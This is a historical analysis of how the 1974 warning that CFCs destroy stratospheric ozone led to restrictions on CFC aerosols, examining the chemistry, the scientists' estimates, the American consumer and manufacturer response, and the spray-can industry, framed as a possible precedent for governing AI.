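# Scientists, consumers and the restriction of CFC aerosols in the 1970s, and what the case shows about governing AI

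## CFCs, the ozone layer and the warning of 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In the early 1970s they were the gas in most American spray cans, and industry also used them in refrigerators, in plastic foams and as solvents. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, break apart there and destroy part of the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. By October 1978 the United States had begun to ban CFCs from most sprays, although nobody had observed any loss of ozone.

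American use of CFC propellants had fallen by about 40 percent before the ban, so regulators were not the only people acting. Many retellings nonetheless say that scientists brought about the regulation without mass public alarm, which may make the case an attractive precedent for people who want governments to act on expert warnings about artificial intelligence. To judge what the scientists contributed, it helps to know what they claimed in 1974, how well they could support it, and what they asked people to do.

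### What CFCs were for

Workers at the General Motors Research Laboratory invented CFCs in the early 1930s, according to Hoffmann and Klauder's *Fluorocarbons*, the environmental impact statement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1978. Among the refrigerants then in use, ethylene was flammable, sulfur dioxide was toxic and corrosive, and ammonia was all three. CFCs liquefied easily, did not burn, had low toxicity and reacted with almost nothing. Their stability comes largely from the strong carbon-fluorine bond, which also strengthens the carbon-chlorine bonds in the same molecule. DuPont sold the compounds as Freon, which had 15 percent of the refrigerant market by 1938, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

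Spray cans came after the Second World War, when researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that a pressurised refrigerant would scatter insecticide as a fine mist, making it much more effective. Low-pressure valves followed in the 1950s, and a mixture of CFC-11 (CFCl₃) and CFC-12 (CF₂Cl₂) became the standard propellant, the gas that pushes a product out of the can. By 1968 annual sales of CFC-powered cans had reached 2.3 billion.

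Hoffmann and Klauder break down American emissions for 1973, the last full year before the warning. Propellants made up 62 percent, refrigerants about 26 percent, solvents about 6 percent and foam-blowing agents about 5 percent. These figures cover fluorocarbons in general, but CFC-11 and CFC-12 made up more than 80 percent of the total. Hair-care products, antiperspirants and deodorants contributed 75 percent of propellant emissions, and other personal products such as cologne and shaving lather another 8 percent. Household cleaners, waxes and room deodorants contributed 6 percent, and pesticides, coatings and food sprays made up most of the rest.

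Multiplying the two shares shows that hair care products, antiperspirants and deodorants accounted for nearly half of all US fluorocarbon emissions. The United States released about 47 percent of the world's total, so these American toiletries produced more than a fifth of global emissions.

Sprays also released their gas fast. Analysts usually assumed that a propellant escaped six months after it was made, whereas a refrigerator could hold its charge for years. None of the uses broke the compounds down, so almost everything that industry made would eventually reach the air. Production was also growing each year. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, excluding the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, reached 1.7 billion pounds in 1973, 11 percent more than in 1972, according to *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a report by the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere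 (IMOS). Federal agencies first examined the problem together through this task force.

### How ozone forms and what it absorbs

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms, while an ordinary oxygen molecule has two. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, which extends from an altitude of about 16 to 50 kilometres over the tropics and begins as low as 8 kilometres near the poles. The air there is calmer than in the troposphere below, so a pollutant that gets in tends to stay for years.

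High-energy ultraviolet light makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen. Each freed atom then joins another oxygen molecule, while some third molecule, M, carries off the excess energy:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ + M → O₃ + M

Ozone makes up only a few molecules per million of the air even where it is most abundant, but it absorbs ultraviolet light very effectively. The light splits an ozone molecule into O₂ and O, which soon recombine, so the radiation becomes heat and the ozone is not used up. A diagram in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) shows that almost no sunlight with a wavelength shorter than about 290 nanometres reaches the ground. Some light between there and 320 nanometres, called UV-B, does get through, and the amount depends on how much ozone is overhead. UV-B was the reason for concern because skin cancers other than melanoma are more common closer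 to the equator, where the sun is higher and the ozone naturally thinner, and experimenters had induced skin cancers in animals with ultraviolet light.

True destruction of ozone happens in other ways, mainly through catalysts, which take part in a reaction and come out of it unchanged. By Hoffmann and Klauder's figures, nitrogen oxides, which come mainly from bacteria at the earth's surface, account for 50 to 60 percent of natural ozone destruction, and hydrogen-containing fragments for about another 10 percent. The amount of ozone depends on the balance between steady production and steady loss. Because a catalyst can act repeatedly, a very small addition of one can shift that balance, which is how a gas present at one part in ten billion could threaten one tens of thousands of times more abundant.

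### The argument step by step

The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* describes how, in 1970, the British scientist James Lovelock used a very sensitive detector he had designed to test the air arriving over western Ireland and found CFCs in it. Most pollutants break down quickly or wash out in rain, but these had crossed the Atlantic. In 1972 DuPont invited the world's producers to a panel on the ecology of fluorocarbons, reasoning that the industry was releasing close to a billion pounds of the chemicals a year and should find out what became of them. Rowland recalled in *Atmospheric Chemistry* that in 1973 he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactive chemistry since 1956, to let him widen his research. He and Molina set out to calculate where CFCs end up.

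Molina and Rowland first looked for ways the lower atmosphere could remove CFCs, and found no significant ones. CFCs do not absorb the wavelengths of sunlight that reach the troposphere, so light does not break them down there. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out of the air, and the few measurements at sea showed no large uptake by the ocean. The hydroxyl radical (OH), a reactive fragment that removes methane from the air, cannot pull a chlorine atom off a CFC because the reaction would need far too much energy. Biological removal seemed unlikely because the compounds hardly occur in nature.

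With nothing to remove them, the gases accumulate, and air motions carry a fraction of them slowly upwards. Between 20 and 40 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light of 175 to 220 nanometres, which passes through a gap between the wavelengths that ordinary oxygen absorbs most strongly and those that ozone absorbs. Light of this kind splits a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. Molina and Rowland calculated that most of the chlorine would appear at 25 to 35 kilometres, in the region of high ozone concentration. There it would start a chain of two reactions:

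Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Added together, with the chlorine cancelling out, they give:

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

These reactions remove an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that would otherwise have formed another ozone molecule. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again with ozone.

Methane usually interrupts the chain. A chlorine atom can take a hydrogen atom from methane and become hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not harm ozone. But at stratospheric temperatures the rate constant for that reaction is only about a thousandth of the one for chlorine and ozone, and methane is relatively scarce over much of the stratosphere, which slows the reaction further. A chlorine atom therefore repeats the cycle many times before it reacts with methane. Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, a survey for the magazine Physics Today, estimated that one atom could destroy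 about a thousand ozone molecules. The interruption may be temporary, since hydroxyl can react with HCl and release the chlorine again. The chain ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks back into the lower atmosphere, where ordinary processes remove it.

Chlorine monoxide (ClO) also reacts with nitric oxide, which complicated the arithmetic by tying the chlorine cycle to the natural nitrogen cycle. The amount of ozone that a given quantity of chlorine destroys therefore depends on the abundance of several other trace gases, and chemists in 1974 knew some of those abundances only roughly. Molina and Rowland said that ClO reacts with oxygen atoms six times faster than nitrogen dioxide does, so they expected the chlorine cycle to be considerably more efficient than the nitrogen cycle. A year later the IMOS task force put the advantage at three to one, molecule for molecule.

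### What they had measured, calculated and assumed

The measurements in the 1974 paper all came from the ground, the lower air or the laboratory. Other scientists had found CFC-11 and CFC-12 throughout the troposphere, in amounts roughly equal to everything industry had ever produced. This was strong evidence that no large process was removing them. Even without a model, production records and air samples together implied lifetimes of more than 10 years for one compound and more than 30 for the other. Chemists had measured the main reaction rates in the laboratory, and Molina and Rowland had extended the measurements of how strongly CFCs absorb ultraviolet light.

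From these they calculated how fast sunlight would break the molecules. By their rates, an average molecule of CFC-11 would last about forty days at 30 kilometres, and one of CFC-12 about a year. At 20 kilometres the molecules would break down roughly a hundred times more slowly. The gases therefore last a long time mainly because they take so long to rise. The two chemists combined the rates of breakdown and ascent and obtained lifetimes in the atmosphere of 40 to 150 years. If industry went on releasing CFCs at the existing rate, concentrations would level off at 10 to 30 times what they were then.

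The weakest part of the calculation was its treatment of how CFCs rise through the atmosphere. It modelled the atmosphere as a single vertical column, although real air moves in three dimensions and its motion varies with season and latitude. It represented all this motion by one set of mixing coefficients, which the two chemists took from earlier models and acknowledged to be substantially uncertain. The figure they used for the intensity of ultraviolet light at 30 kilometres could be wrong by a factor of two or three. They also assumed that no other major removal process would be found, and that all the relevant chemistry took place between gases. They wrote that essentially nothing was known about reactions on the surfaces of particles.

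Rowland told Lubkin that, at the time of the first warning, the scientific literature contained no measurements of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. So in June 1974 scientists had good evidence from the bottom of the atmosphere and from the laboratory, but they had to infer what happened higher up.

### How much ozone, and by when

In their Nature paper, the two chemists compared CFCs with high-flying aircraft rather than estimating the percentage of ozone that CFCs would destroy. They calculated that if production stayed at its 1972 rate, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the earth. Researchers had already estimated that the same flow of nitric oxide from the aircraft would reduce total ozone by 6 percent. A reader could infer that CFCs would destroy several percent or more, and the chemists called for better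 estimates in the immediate future.

Estimates of the ozone loss followed within months. Crutzen (1974), in *Estimates of possible future ozone reductions from continued use of fluoro‐chloro‐methanes*, calculated that total ozone would fall by about 10 percent, mostly above 30 kilometres. Lower down he expected much smaller losses and perhaps a slight gain, because thinner ozone above lets through more ultraviolet light, which makes new ozone below. Rowland and Molina (1975), in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, estimated that CFCs had already removed about 1 percent of the ozone and would eventually remove as much as 15 or 20 percent. In *Freon*, a short Science News report from September 1974, Rowland spoke of a 10 percent loss within fifty years.

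These figures are easy to confuse, since they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Emissions assumed | Ozone loss | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crutzen, 1974 | Present production, unchanged | About 10% | No date given |
| Rowland, in Science News, September 1974 | Growth of 9% a year | 10% | Within 50 years |
| Rowland and Molina, 1975 | Present rate, indefinitely | Up to 15 or 20% | Eventual |
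| IMOS task force, June 1975 | 1972 rate | About 7% | Eventual |
| Rowland, in Lubkin, October 1975 | 1972 rate | 7–13% | Eventual |

Most of the rows give steady-state depletion, the ozone loss that would eventually occur, after many decades, if emissions continued at a constant rate. None of these sources predicted a loss of 7 or 10 percent within fifteen years, though some later summaries say they did. Accounts of the research began misstating the assumptions behind the numbers almost at once. Science News reported that CFC concentrations would rise 10- to 30-fold if production kept growing by 9 percent a year, but Molina and Rowland had derived that range for constant production.

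The estimates in the table vary widely, but the variation does not change the nature of the problem. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences put the loss at about 7 percent. The delay was more troubling. CFCs already in the lower air would keep rising into the stratosphere after industry stopped making them, so ozone would continue to fall for about a decade before starting a recovery that might take a century.

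Waiting for proof was therefore a poor option. Ozone at middle latitudes varies by about 25 percent between seasons, and in winter by about 10 percent from day to day. The IMOS task force judged that only an average fall of 5 to 10 percent, lasting several years, could be attributed to human activity with reasonable confidence. Its best estimate of the loss so far was 0.5 to 1 percent. A government that waited to detect the damage would have had to accept several times that loss, which would then have kept growing for years after it acted. This reasoning holds only if the theory is right, and regulators depended on a handful of specialists to judge that.

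### A field that already existed

Few people in 1974 could have checked the claim, and most of them had spent the previous years debating whether aircraft would damage the ozone layer. In 1970 Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist working in Stockholm, had shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone at about the rate sunlight produces it. Halstead Harrison and then Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, warned that the exhaust from a fleet of supersonic transports would put nitrogen oxides directly into the stratosphere. The US Department of Transportation responded in 1971 with the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, a three-year study on which it spent $21 million. Other agencies spent an estimated $60 million more in connection with it.

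That money paid for much of the research the CFC question would need, including models of vertical mixing, more accurate reaction rates, and studies of how extra ultraviolet light affects living things. Without the aircraft dispute, Molina and Rowland would have had no 6 percent figure to compare their chlorine with. They discussed their work with Johnston before publishing it. Rowland (1995) recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that he also sent a preprint to Crutzen, who invited him to lecture in Stockholm in April 1974, two months before the paper appeared.

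Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, then at the University of Michigan, had already presented at a 1973 conference in Kyoto the cycle by which chlorine destroys ozone. It seemed a curiosity because no one knew of a natural source that would bring much chlorine into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland identified a source in the CFCs used in products such as hair spray. Cicerone later told UCI News that, until then, almost everyone would have found it "preposterous" that spray cans could change the environment of the whole planet.

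Other groups could repeat the calculation quickly by adding chlorine chemistry to models they had already written for aircraft exhaust. Michael McElroy, Steven Wofsy and a colleague at Harvard did so, as did Crutzen, Cicerone's group at Michigan, and teams at Livermore and NASA. By October 1975 Lubkin had counted at least five full one-dimensional calculations and one in two dimensions. Their results agreed within a factor of about two.

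Each group made its own estimate of sunlight at different altitudes and handled the chemistry in its own way, so their agreement showed that the result did not depend on a mistake made at Irvine. But most of the groups represented the atmosphere as a single column, and all used much the same laboratory data. Every model would also have left out any important reaction that nobody had thought of.

The laboratory data were also still changing. In the autumn of 1974 a new rate for the reaction of hydroxyl with hydrogen chloride raised the predicted ozone loss by a factor of about 1.4. Revised rates for the reactions of chlorine with ozone and with methane then lowered it by a factor of about two. Rowland argued that his prediction was essentially unchanged. Taken at face value, the revisions together reduced the predicted loss by about 30 percent, which was small only relative to the uncertainty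 everyone then accepted.

Measurements from balloons and aircraft tested the theory more independently. By late 1975 Alan Lazrus of the National Center for Atmospheric Research had found hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere, and more of it at greater heights, as expected if something were carrying chlorine up from below and releasing it there. Two other teams measured the CFCs themselves and found that CFC-11 disappeared at a lower altitude than CFC-12, consistent with its faster breakup in ultraviolet light. I think these results are the best early evidence for the theory, because the gases could easily have behaved otherwise. The measurements confirmed that CFCs rise and break apart, but not that the chlorine was destroying ozone. Scientists still had to measure chlorine monoxide, the other half of the catalytic cycle.

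### From Nature to the newspapers

The paper appeared in Nature on 28 June 1974 and, according to Rowland (1987) in *This Week's Citation Classic*, went almost unnoticed. Its title, "Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes", was technical, and its text did not mention skin cancer. Molina and Rowland meanwhile set out the whole calculation in a report of about 150 pages for the Atomic Energy Commission. National coverage came in September, after they presented their findings at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and held a press conference.

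*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) records that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group founded by lawyers, worked with Rowland and Molina on the presentation. The two chemists now warned that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, as well as genetic mutations, crop damage and possibly drastic changes in climate. On 21 September Science News reported a smaller figure, 8,000 extra cases that year from the 1 percent of ozone that Rowland thought was already gone. Both figures assume 8,000 cases for each percent of ozone lost, but the larger one was a projection for several decades later, which a newspaper reader might not have noticed.

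Some would say that the scientists had gone beyond science at this point, because the figure of 80,000 depended on two uncertain estimates. They took the second, the skin-cancer ratio, from National Academy of Sciences statistics. But a warning published only in Nature would have reached almost nobody who could act on it. Andersen and colleagues note that few scientists took the claim seriously enough to support it in public, even though other papers cited it 67 times in 1975 alone. Specialists were evidently reading and checking it.

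Molina and Rowland called for a boycott and a ban of CFC sprays for cosmetic and convenience use, such as hair spray, deodorant and household insecticide, but not of refrigerators and air conditioners. Sprays were a sensible place to start because they were the largest source of CFC emissions, they released their gas within months, and a pump, a stick or a different propellant could do the same jobs.

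The scientists were asking shoppers for a boycott and the government for a ban, and within four years they had something close to both. Sales of CFC sprays fell steeply, and federal agencies then prohibited most of those that remained. An influential account by the political scientist Peter Haas gives a network of experts the main credit for ozone policy. But many Americans had already stopped buying CFC sprays when officials banned them in 1978, so it is not obvious whether the officials were following the scientists or the public.

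## How American consumers responded, 1974–1977

Hoffmann and Klauder estimated that American fluorocarbon emissions from propellants fell about 40 percent before the federal ban, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Oregon and Minnesota were the only states with laws against selling CFC sprays. These totals do not show whether shoppers were avoiding sprays or manufacturers were changing the propellant. They also do not show how worried consumers were, since people could change deodorants without being frightened.

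### What fell, and when

Hoffmann and Klauder estimated the 300 million pounds by taking roughly 40 percent off the estimate for 1973, because CFC makers had reported that their sales for propellant use dropped by that proportion over the previous three years. Those three years probably began in 1974, when American fluorocarbon production was about 4 percent higher than in 1973, so the true figure for 1977 could be slightly above 300 million. The same two numbers appear as the latest official statistics in the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), but they look like a repetition of the same estimate rather than a second one.

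Production records give a rough timetable of the response. American output of all fluorocarbons grew by nearly 13 percent in 1973 and by 4 percent in 1974, most of which had passed before newspapers took up the story. In 1975 world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by about 15 percent, and American production by about 20 percent. The United States accounted for about half of the total, so on Hoffmann and Klauder's figures its decline would have lowered world production by only about 10 percent. Resources, a magazine published by the research institute Resources for the Future, nevertheless attributed all of the world's decrease that year to the United States. Either American use fell by closer to 30 percent or other countries cut back too.

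These figures also include refrigerants, foams and solvents. Aerosols accounted for 61.8 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in the United States in 1974, according to OECD data reproduced in Bohm's *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*. If aerosols accounted for all of the 1975 drop in the American figures, their use of CFCs fell by nearly a third that year, and most of the 40 percent decline had happened by December. If the recession also reduced orders for car air conditioners and foam, aerosol use fell less in 1975 and more afterwards. *Resources* reported a further decrease in 1976, so the change outlasted the initial publicity.

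By 1977 the fall in American propellant emissions was large enough to affect the world total. *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978), a study for the European Commission, put world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 851 thousand metric tons in 1974, the peak year, and 755 thousand in 1977, a drop of 96 thousand. American propellant emissions fell by an estimated 211 million pounds, which is also about 96 thousand metric tons. The match is partly luck, because other uses and other countries were changing too, but it gives an idea of how much American sprays mattered.

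An EPA rule in the Federal Register (1993) credits the 1978 ban with cutting CFC use in American aerosols by about 95 percent. If that cut is measured from the 1973 level, more than two-fifths of it had already happened by 1977.

### Cans sold and the gas inside them

The amount of CFC that sprays used can be written as a product of three quantities:

CFC used = cans sold × share of cans using CFCs × CFC per can

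The last term is the average for cans that contain CFCs. The number of cans falls when people switch to sticks, roll-ons and pumps, or do without. The share with CFCs falls when a manufacturer uses another gas in the same product, and the amount per can falls when chemists find a formula that needs less propellant.

The few available counts of cans from these years are enough to reject the common claim that American sales of spray cans halved. In the spring of 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission put annual sales at 2.4 billion cans of all kinds, so sales would have had to fall from 4.8 billion. But an industry survey counted only 2.989 billion cans filled in 1992, the highest number up to then, according to *Aerosols Give Big Business and Public Big Boom* (1994), a report by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. Total sales therefore cannot have fallen by more than about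 20 percent.

The origin of the claim is unclear. A writer could have rounded the 40 percent drop in CFC propellant up to half. CPSC also estimated that only a third to a half of cans still used CFCs in 1977, and someone may have turned that estimate into a claim about sales.

Sales in 1973 were thus below 2.99 billion cans and probably above the 2.3 billion given for 1968. The 1968 figure more likely covered all sprays, although writers usually describe it as a count of CFC-powered cans. If it counted only those, and sprays took the same share of CFC production as in 1973, each can would have held little more than two ounces of the gas.

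The table below applies the identity to 1973 and 1977. The 1973 total of 2.9 billion cans is made up but possible. For 1977, the table uses CPSC's total and the upper end of its range for the share of cans containing CFCs, which together give 1.2 billion CFC cans. Dividing 300 million pounds by that number gives a quarter of a pound per can, and the example assumes the same amount for 1973.

| | 1973 | 1977 | Change |
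|---|---|---|---|
| Cans sold | 2.9 billion (illustrative) | 2.4 billion | −17% |
| Share using CFCs | 70% (implied) | 50% | −29% |
| CFC per can | 0.25 lb (assumed) | 0.25 lb (implied) | None |
| CFC used | 508 million lb | 300 million lb | −41% |

On these numbers, the share of cans using CFCs fell more than the total number of cans, which seems to point to manufacturers as the cause. However, this comparison can understate the shoppers' effect. People worried about ozone would mostly have stopped buying products that contained CFCs, such as spray deodorants, which would have reduced the share as well as the total.

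In the example, sales of CFC cans fall by 830 million, while sales of cans with a different gas rise by 330 million. The new cans therefore replace about 40 percent of the lost CFC cans, and the other 60 percent are not replaced by any spray can.

This split depends heavily on the total for 1973. If Americans bought 2.5 billion cans that year instead of 2.9 billion, total sales fell by only about 100 million cans, and cans with other gases replaced nearly nine-tenths of the lost CFC cans. CFC cans would then have made up 81 percent of the market in 1973. This is close to the estimate of about 80 percent that a legislator's intern gave in the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975). An intern's round number is weak evidence, though, and the available counts are about as consistent with shoppers having caused most of the drop in CFC cans as with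 manufacturers having caused it.

European records are better, although they cover only one year of change. According to Kendall and colleagues, the European Community produced 1,874 million spray cans in 1976 and 1,867 million in 1977, a fall of 0.4 percent. Sales of CFCs for aerosols fell 7.8 percent over the same year, from 182.1 to 167.8 thousand tons. The average amount of CFC per can, counting cans that used other gases, fell from about 97 grams to 90. Unless fillers were using up stocks of gas, nearly all of the decline in sales came from this lower average rather than from making fewer cans. A fall in CFC use therefore does not by itself show that people had stopped buying sprays.

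### Shoppers, manufacturers and the recession

Hoffmann and Klauder, writing for the FDA, thought the American decline probably resulted from public concern about health and the environment and from an intensive industry advertising campaign in 1977 that promoted other ways of dispensing products. Resources attributed the fall in 1975 to "adverse publicity". Neither account tried to measure how much each cause contributed, but the order of events gives some indication.

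Advertising in 1977 cannot explain a fall that began in 1975, though it may well have speeded up the change. Companies that promoted pumps that year were partly responding to customers who had already gone looking for an alternative, and preparing the rest for a ban that the agencies had announced the previous autumn. The federal warning labels cannot explain the fall either, because the FDA required them only on sprays shipped after October 1977. CPSC said the labels were meant to encourage consumers to cut back voluntarily while the ban was taking effect, but most of the decline had probably happened by then.

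The recession is a more serious rival explanation for the first year. The American economy contracted from late 1973 until March 1975, and households short of money could have cut back on hair spray. But fluorocarbon production rose in 1974, well into the recession, and CFC use kept falling in 1976, during the recovery. Europe had a recession too, yet Kendall and colleagues found that the Community used about 10 thousand tons more CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1977 than in 1974. The comparison is imperfect because it covers all uses, including foam, for which European demand was growing. Even so, it makes the recession unlikely to be the only cause of the two-fifths fall in CFCs used in American sprays.

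Manufacturers had their own reasons to change propellants. The main substitutes, hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, cost less. CPSC found that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less than similar products with them, and some companies had been moving to hydrocarbons before anyone worried about ozone.

Other companies had kept using CFCs because they worked better. Resources noted that CFCs did not burn, had no smell, and gave a fine spray at nearly constant pressure until the can was empty. Hydrocarbons are highly flammable, compressed gases lose pressure as the can empties, and pumps do not easily produce a fine, even mist. The savings from switching had not persuaded these companies before 1974.

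The ozone theory made CFCs a commercial risk. In June 1975 the IMOS task force wrote that restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978, so a company planning a new deodorant had to consider that the product might soon be illegal, even if no customer had complained. That month Johnson Wax announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines, according to SC Johnson's *CFCs Out of Aerosol*. Part of the 40 percent decline before the ban happened because companies expected one, so it is misleading to call the whole decline a consumer boycott.

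Consumers could act faster than manufacturers, which suggests that they moved first. A shopper can change deodorants on the next trip to the store, while a manufacturer has to find a formula that works with the new gas and may need new valves and a filling plant that can handle flammable materials. Kendall and colleagues judged that even three years' notice would be somewhat short for a smooth changeover in Europe.

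I therefore think shoppers probably led the decline in 1975 and reformulation became more important later. Kendall and colleagues reported that most American aerosol production had converted by October 1978, mainly to hydrocarbons. The EPA told consumers that month that they might not notice any difference in their favourite sprays. But by then every company had to meet the deadline for the coming ban, so this is weak evidence about who caused the decline three years earlier.

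### Concern, cheap changes and alarm

News of the theory reached the general public. In an episode of the sitcom *All in the Family* from the 1974–75 season, a young husband tells his wife that he does not want to bring children into a deteriorating world. He picks up her can of hair spray, calls it a killer, and explains that its gases rise into the sky and destroy the ozone.

Accounts of the controversy date the *All in the Family* episode to 1 February 1975 and put its audience at 43 million. That day was a Saturday, the night the programme aired that season. The audience figure is plausible. The programme was the most popular on American television, with an average rating of 30.2, meaning that about 30 percent of homes with a television were watching. That was some 20 million homes, so 43 million viewers would require about two people per home. The episode is good evidence that the writers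 expected a mass audience to understand the reference. It is impossible to tell whether the episode changed what anybody bought, because newspapers had been covering the theory since the previous September.

State politicians took up the subject quickly. At the end of April 1975, seven months after the first national coverage, members of the Nevada Assembly's environment committee were discussing a bill so broad that it covered selling or possessing for use "any aerosol containers". One member asked whether sprays needed CFCs and learned that manufacturers could use other gases. Hoffmann and Klauder counted at least 29 states that had considered a ban, a warning label or a request for federal action. The bills show that legislators thought the issue worth their time, but they don't establish that voters were worried, because a well-organised campaign can produce bills just as readily.

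Writing from Europe in 1978, Kendall and colleagues recalled that the controversy had caused "considerable public anxiety, particularly in the USA". They also found considerable public awareness of the issue throughout the European Community, where environmental organisations were pressing for early action against CFC sprays. But aerosol sales did not slump there as they had in the United States. Knowing about the theory was evidently not enough to change what people bought. Americans may have been more worried than Europeans, or their stores may have offered more alternatives. The sales figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

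Sales are an indirect measure of concern about ozone. People can believe the threat is real and want the government to deal with it, yet keep using the same hair spray. Others can buy a pump because it is cheaper, or because the store has stopped stocking the old can, without having any opinion about the stratosphere. Answers to the same survey question in 1974 and 1977 would be much better evidence of how Americans felt than the amount of propellant sold.

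Giving up CFC sprays was also an unusually easy way for consumers to act on their concern. The substitutes generally cost less, and their main drawback was a slightly coarser mist or a deodorant that took longer to dry. Molina and Rowland had not asked anyone to give up a refrigerator or an air-conditioned car. The American response therefore does not show whether people would have paid more or made larger sacrifices to protect the ozone layer.

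If a third of 2.4 billion cans still used CFCs in 1977, the lower end of CPSC's range, Americans were buying at least 800 million CFC sprays a year three years after scientists had linked them to skin cancer. Widespread alarm would probably have reduced purchases further. Still, consumers were not indifferent, since the 40 percent fall began before there were any federal labels or bans. The familiar description of the case as regulation without mass public alarm may well be correct about alarm, but it leaves out considerable public concern and a large change in the market.

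### Where spray cans ranked among other hazards

In the late 1970s, psychologists asked three groups of lay people and one group of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including spray cans. Paul Slovic, one of the researchers, published the rankings in *Science* in 1987. A rank of 1 means that a group considered the item the riskiest.

| Group | Number of people | Rank of spray cans |
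|---|---|---|
| College students | 30 | 13 |
| League of Women Voters members | 40 | 14 |
| Active Club members | 25 | 23 |
| Experts | 15 | 26 |

The League of Women Voters is a civic organisation, and the Active Club members were business and professional people. *Rating the Risks*, an earlier report of the study, says that participants ranked the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion. A score of 12 meant that an item was 1.2 times as risky as the least risky item, and a score of 200 meant 20 times. The researchers urged participants to compare the scores they had given and adjust them until they seemed right.

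League members and students both ranked nuclear power first and placed spray cans near the middle of the list. All three lay groups agreed that motorcycles and handguns were very risky and that vaccinations and home appliances were relatively safe, but they disagreed about sprays. The Active Club's ranking was much closer to the experts' than to those of the other lay groups, so describing a single public attitude would be misleading even for these 95 people. They were not a random sample of Americans, and in groups this small a few unusual answers could move an item several places.

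The researchers chose their 15 experts from around the country for their professional involvement in assessing risk. The group included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, but no atmospheric chemists, so their ranking does not show what the specialists who had tested Molina and Rowland's theory believed. The figures therefore cannot establish that the public worried about spray cans more than those specialists did, which would be the reverse of the usual story about ozone.

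Experts and lay people also seem to have meant different things by risk. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' average scores followed these estimates so closely that *Rating the Risks* concluded that experts equated a technology's risk with the number of people it killed each year. Lay people's scores were only moderately related to annual deaths.

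To find out what else mattered to people, the researchers had each group rate the 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether people faced the hazard voluntarily, whether its effects were delayed, and how much dread it inspired. They also asked for estimates of the deaths in an ordinary year and in a disastrous one. These estimates, combined with the ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' scores.

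Counting annual deaths is a reasonable way to compare motorcycles with power mowers, but it misses almost all of the ozone problem. The harm that Molina and Rowland predicted was mostly decades away, and most of the extra skin cancers would be of kinds that rarely kill. An expert who counted current deaths could therefore rank spray cans 26th and still accept the whole theory.

The lay rankings are also hard to interpret because the researchers asked about spray cans, not about CFCs or ozone. Spray cans can explode, catch fire or irritate the lungs, so a League member who ranked them 14th may have been thinking of those dangers or of damage to the ozone layer.

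## How industry resisted, and where it divided

The companies that depended on spray cans had different things to lose after 1974. Six chemical firms made the CFCs, hundreds of smaller firms filled the cans, and the brands mainly needed people to keep buying their deodorant and hair spray. The chemical firms led the resistance to regulation, and a brand was the first to break with them in public.

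### Producers, fillers and brands

The IMOS task force drew on trade reports to list the American producers and the amount of fluorocarbons each could make in 1973.

| Producer | Plants | Capacity (million pounds a year) |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 6 | 500 |
| Allied Chemical | 4 | 310 |
| Union Carbide | 1 | 200 |
| Pennwalt | 2 | 115 |
| Kaiser | 1 | 50 |
| Racon | 1 | 20 |

DuPont had about 42 percent of the total. Sprays were the largest use of CFCs, so banning them would leave a lot of expensive equipment idle. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business after the federal ban.

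CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Smith put them at about 2 percent of the company's sales in the 1980s, and from 1974 to 1979 the CFC business made an after-tax profit of only 1.6 percent of its revenue. That hardly seems enough to justify a national campaign, but DuPont had other uses of CFCs to protect besides aerosols, and anyone who accepted that CFCs from spray cans destroyed ozone would have to accept that CFCs leaking from air conditioners did too.

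DuPont had also been planning for growth. The magazine New Times reported that the company was building a plant in Corpus Christi, Texas, for more than $100 million that would double its Freon output by 1980. A legislator gave the article to the Nevada Legislature in April 1975. The IMOS task force said in its June report that it knew of no plans to build new capacity in the next three years. It may have counted the Texas plant as existing capacity, since Corpus Christi was on its list.

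Fillers and valve makers depended more on aerosol cans than on CFCs, because a can of hair spray propelled by butane still needs a valve and someone to fill it. These firms could survive a change of propellant if they could afford the conversion, but not a widespread consumer rejection of sprays. The task force cited an industry survey that had contacted 268 companies with filling lines, and ten valve makers that had sold 3.1 billion valves in 1973.

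Brands had the most freedom, because they could sell the same deodorant as a stick. Many brands did not use CFCs. DuPont told the task force that fluorocarbons propelled 50 to 60 percent of aerosol cans, well below the 80 percent the Nevada intern had given, and most household sprays already used another propellant.

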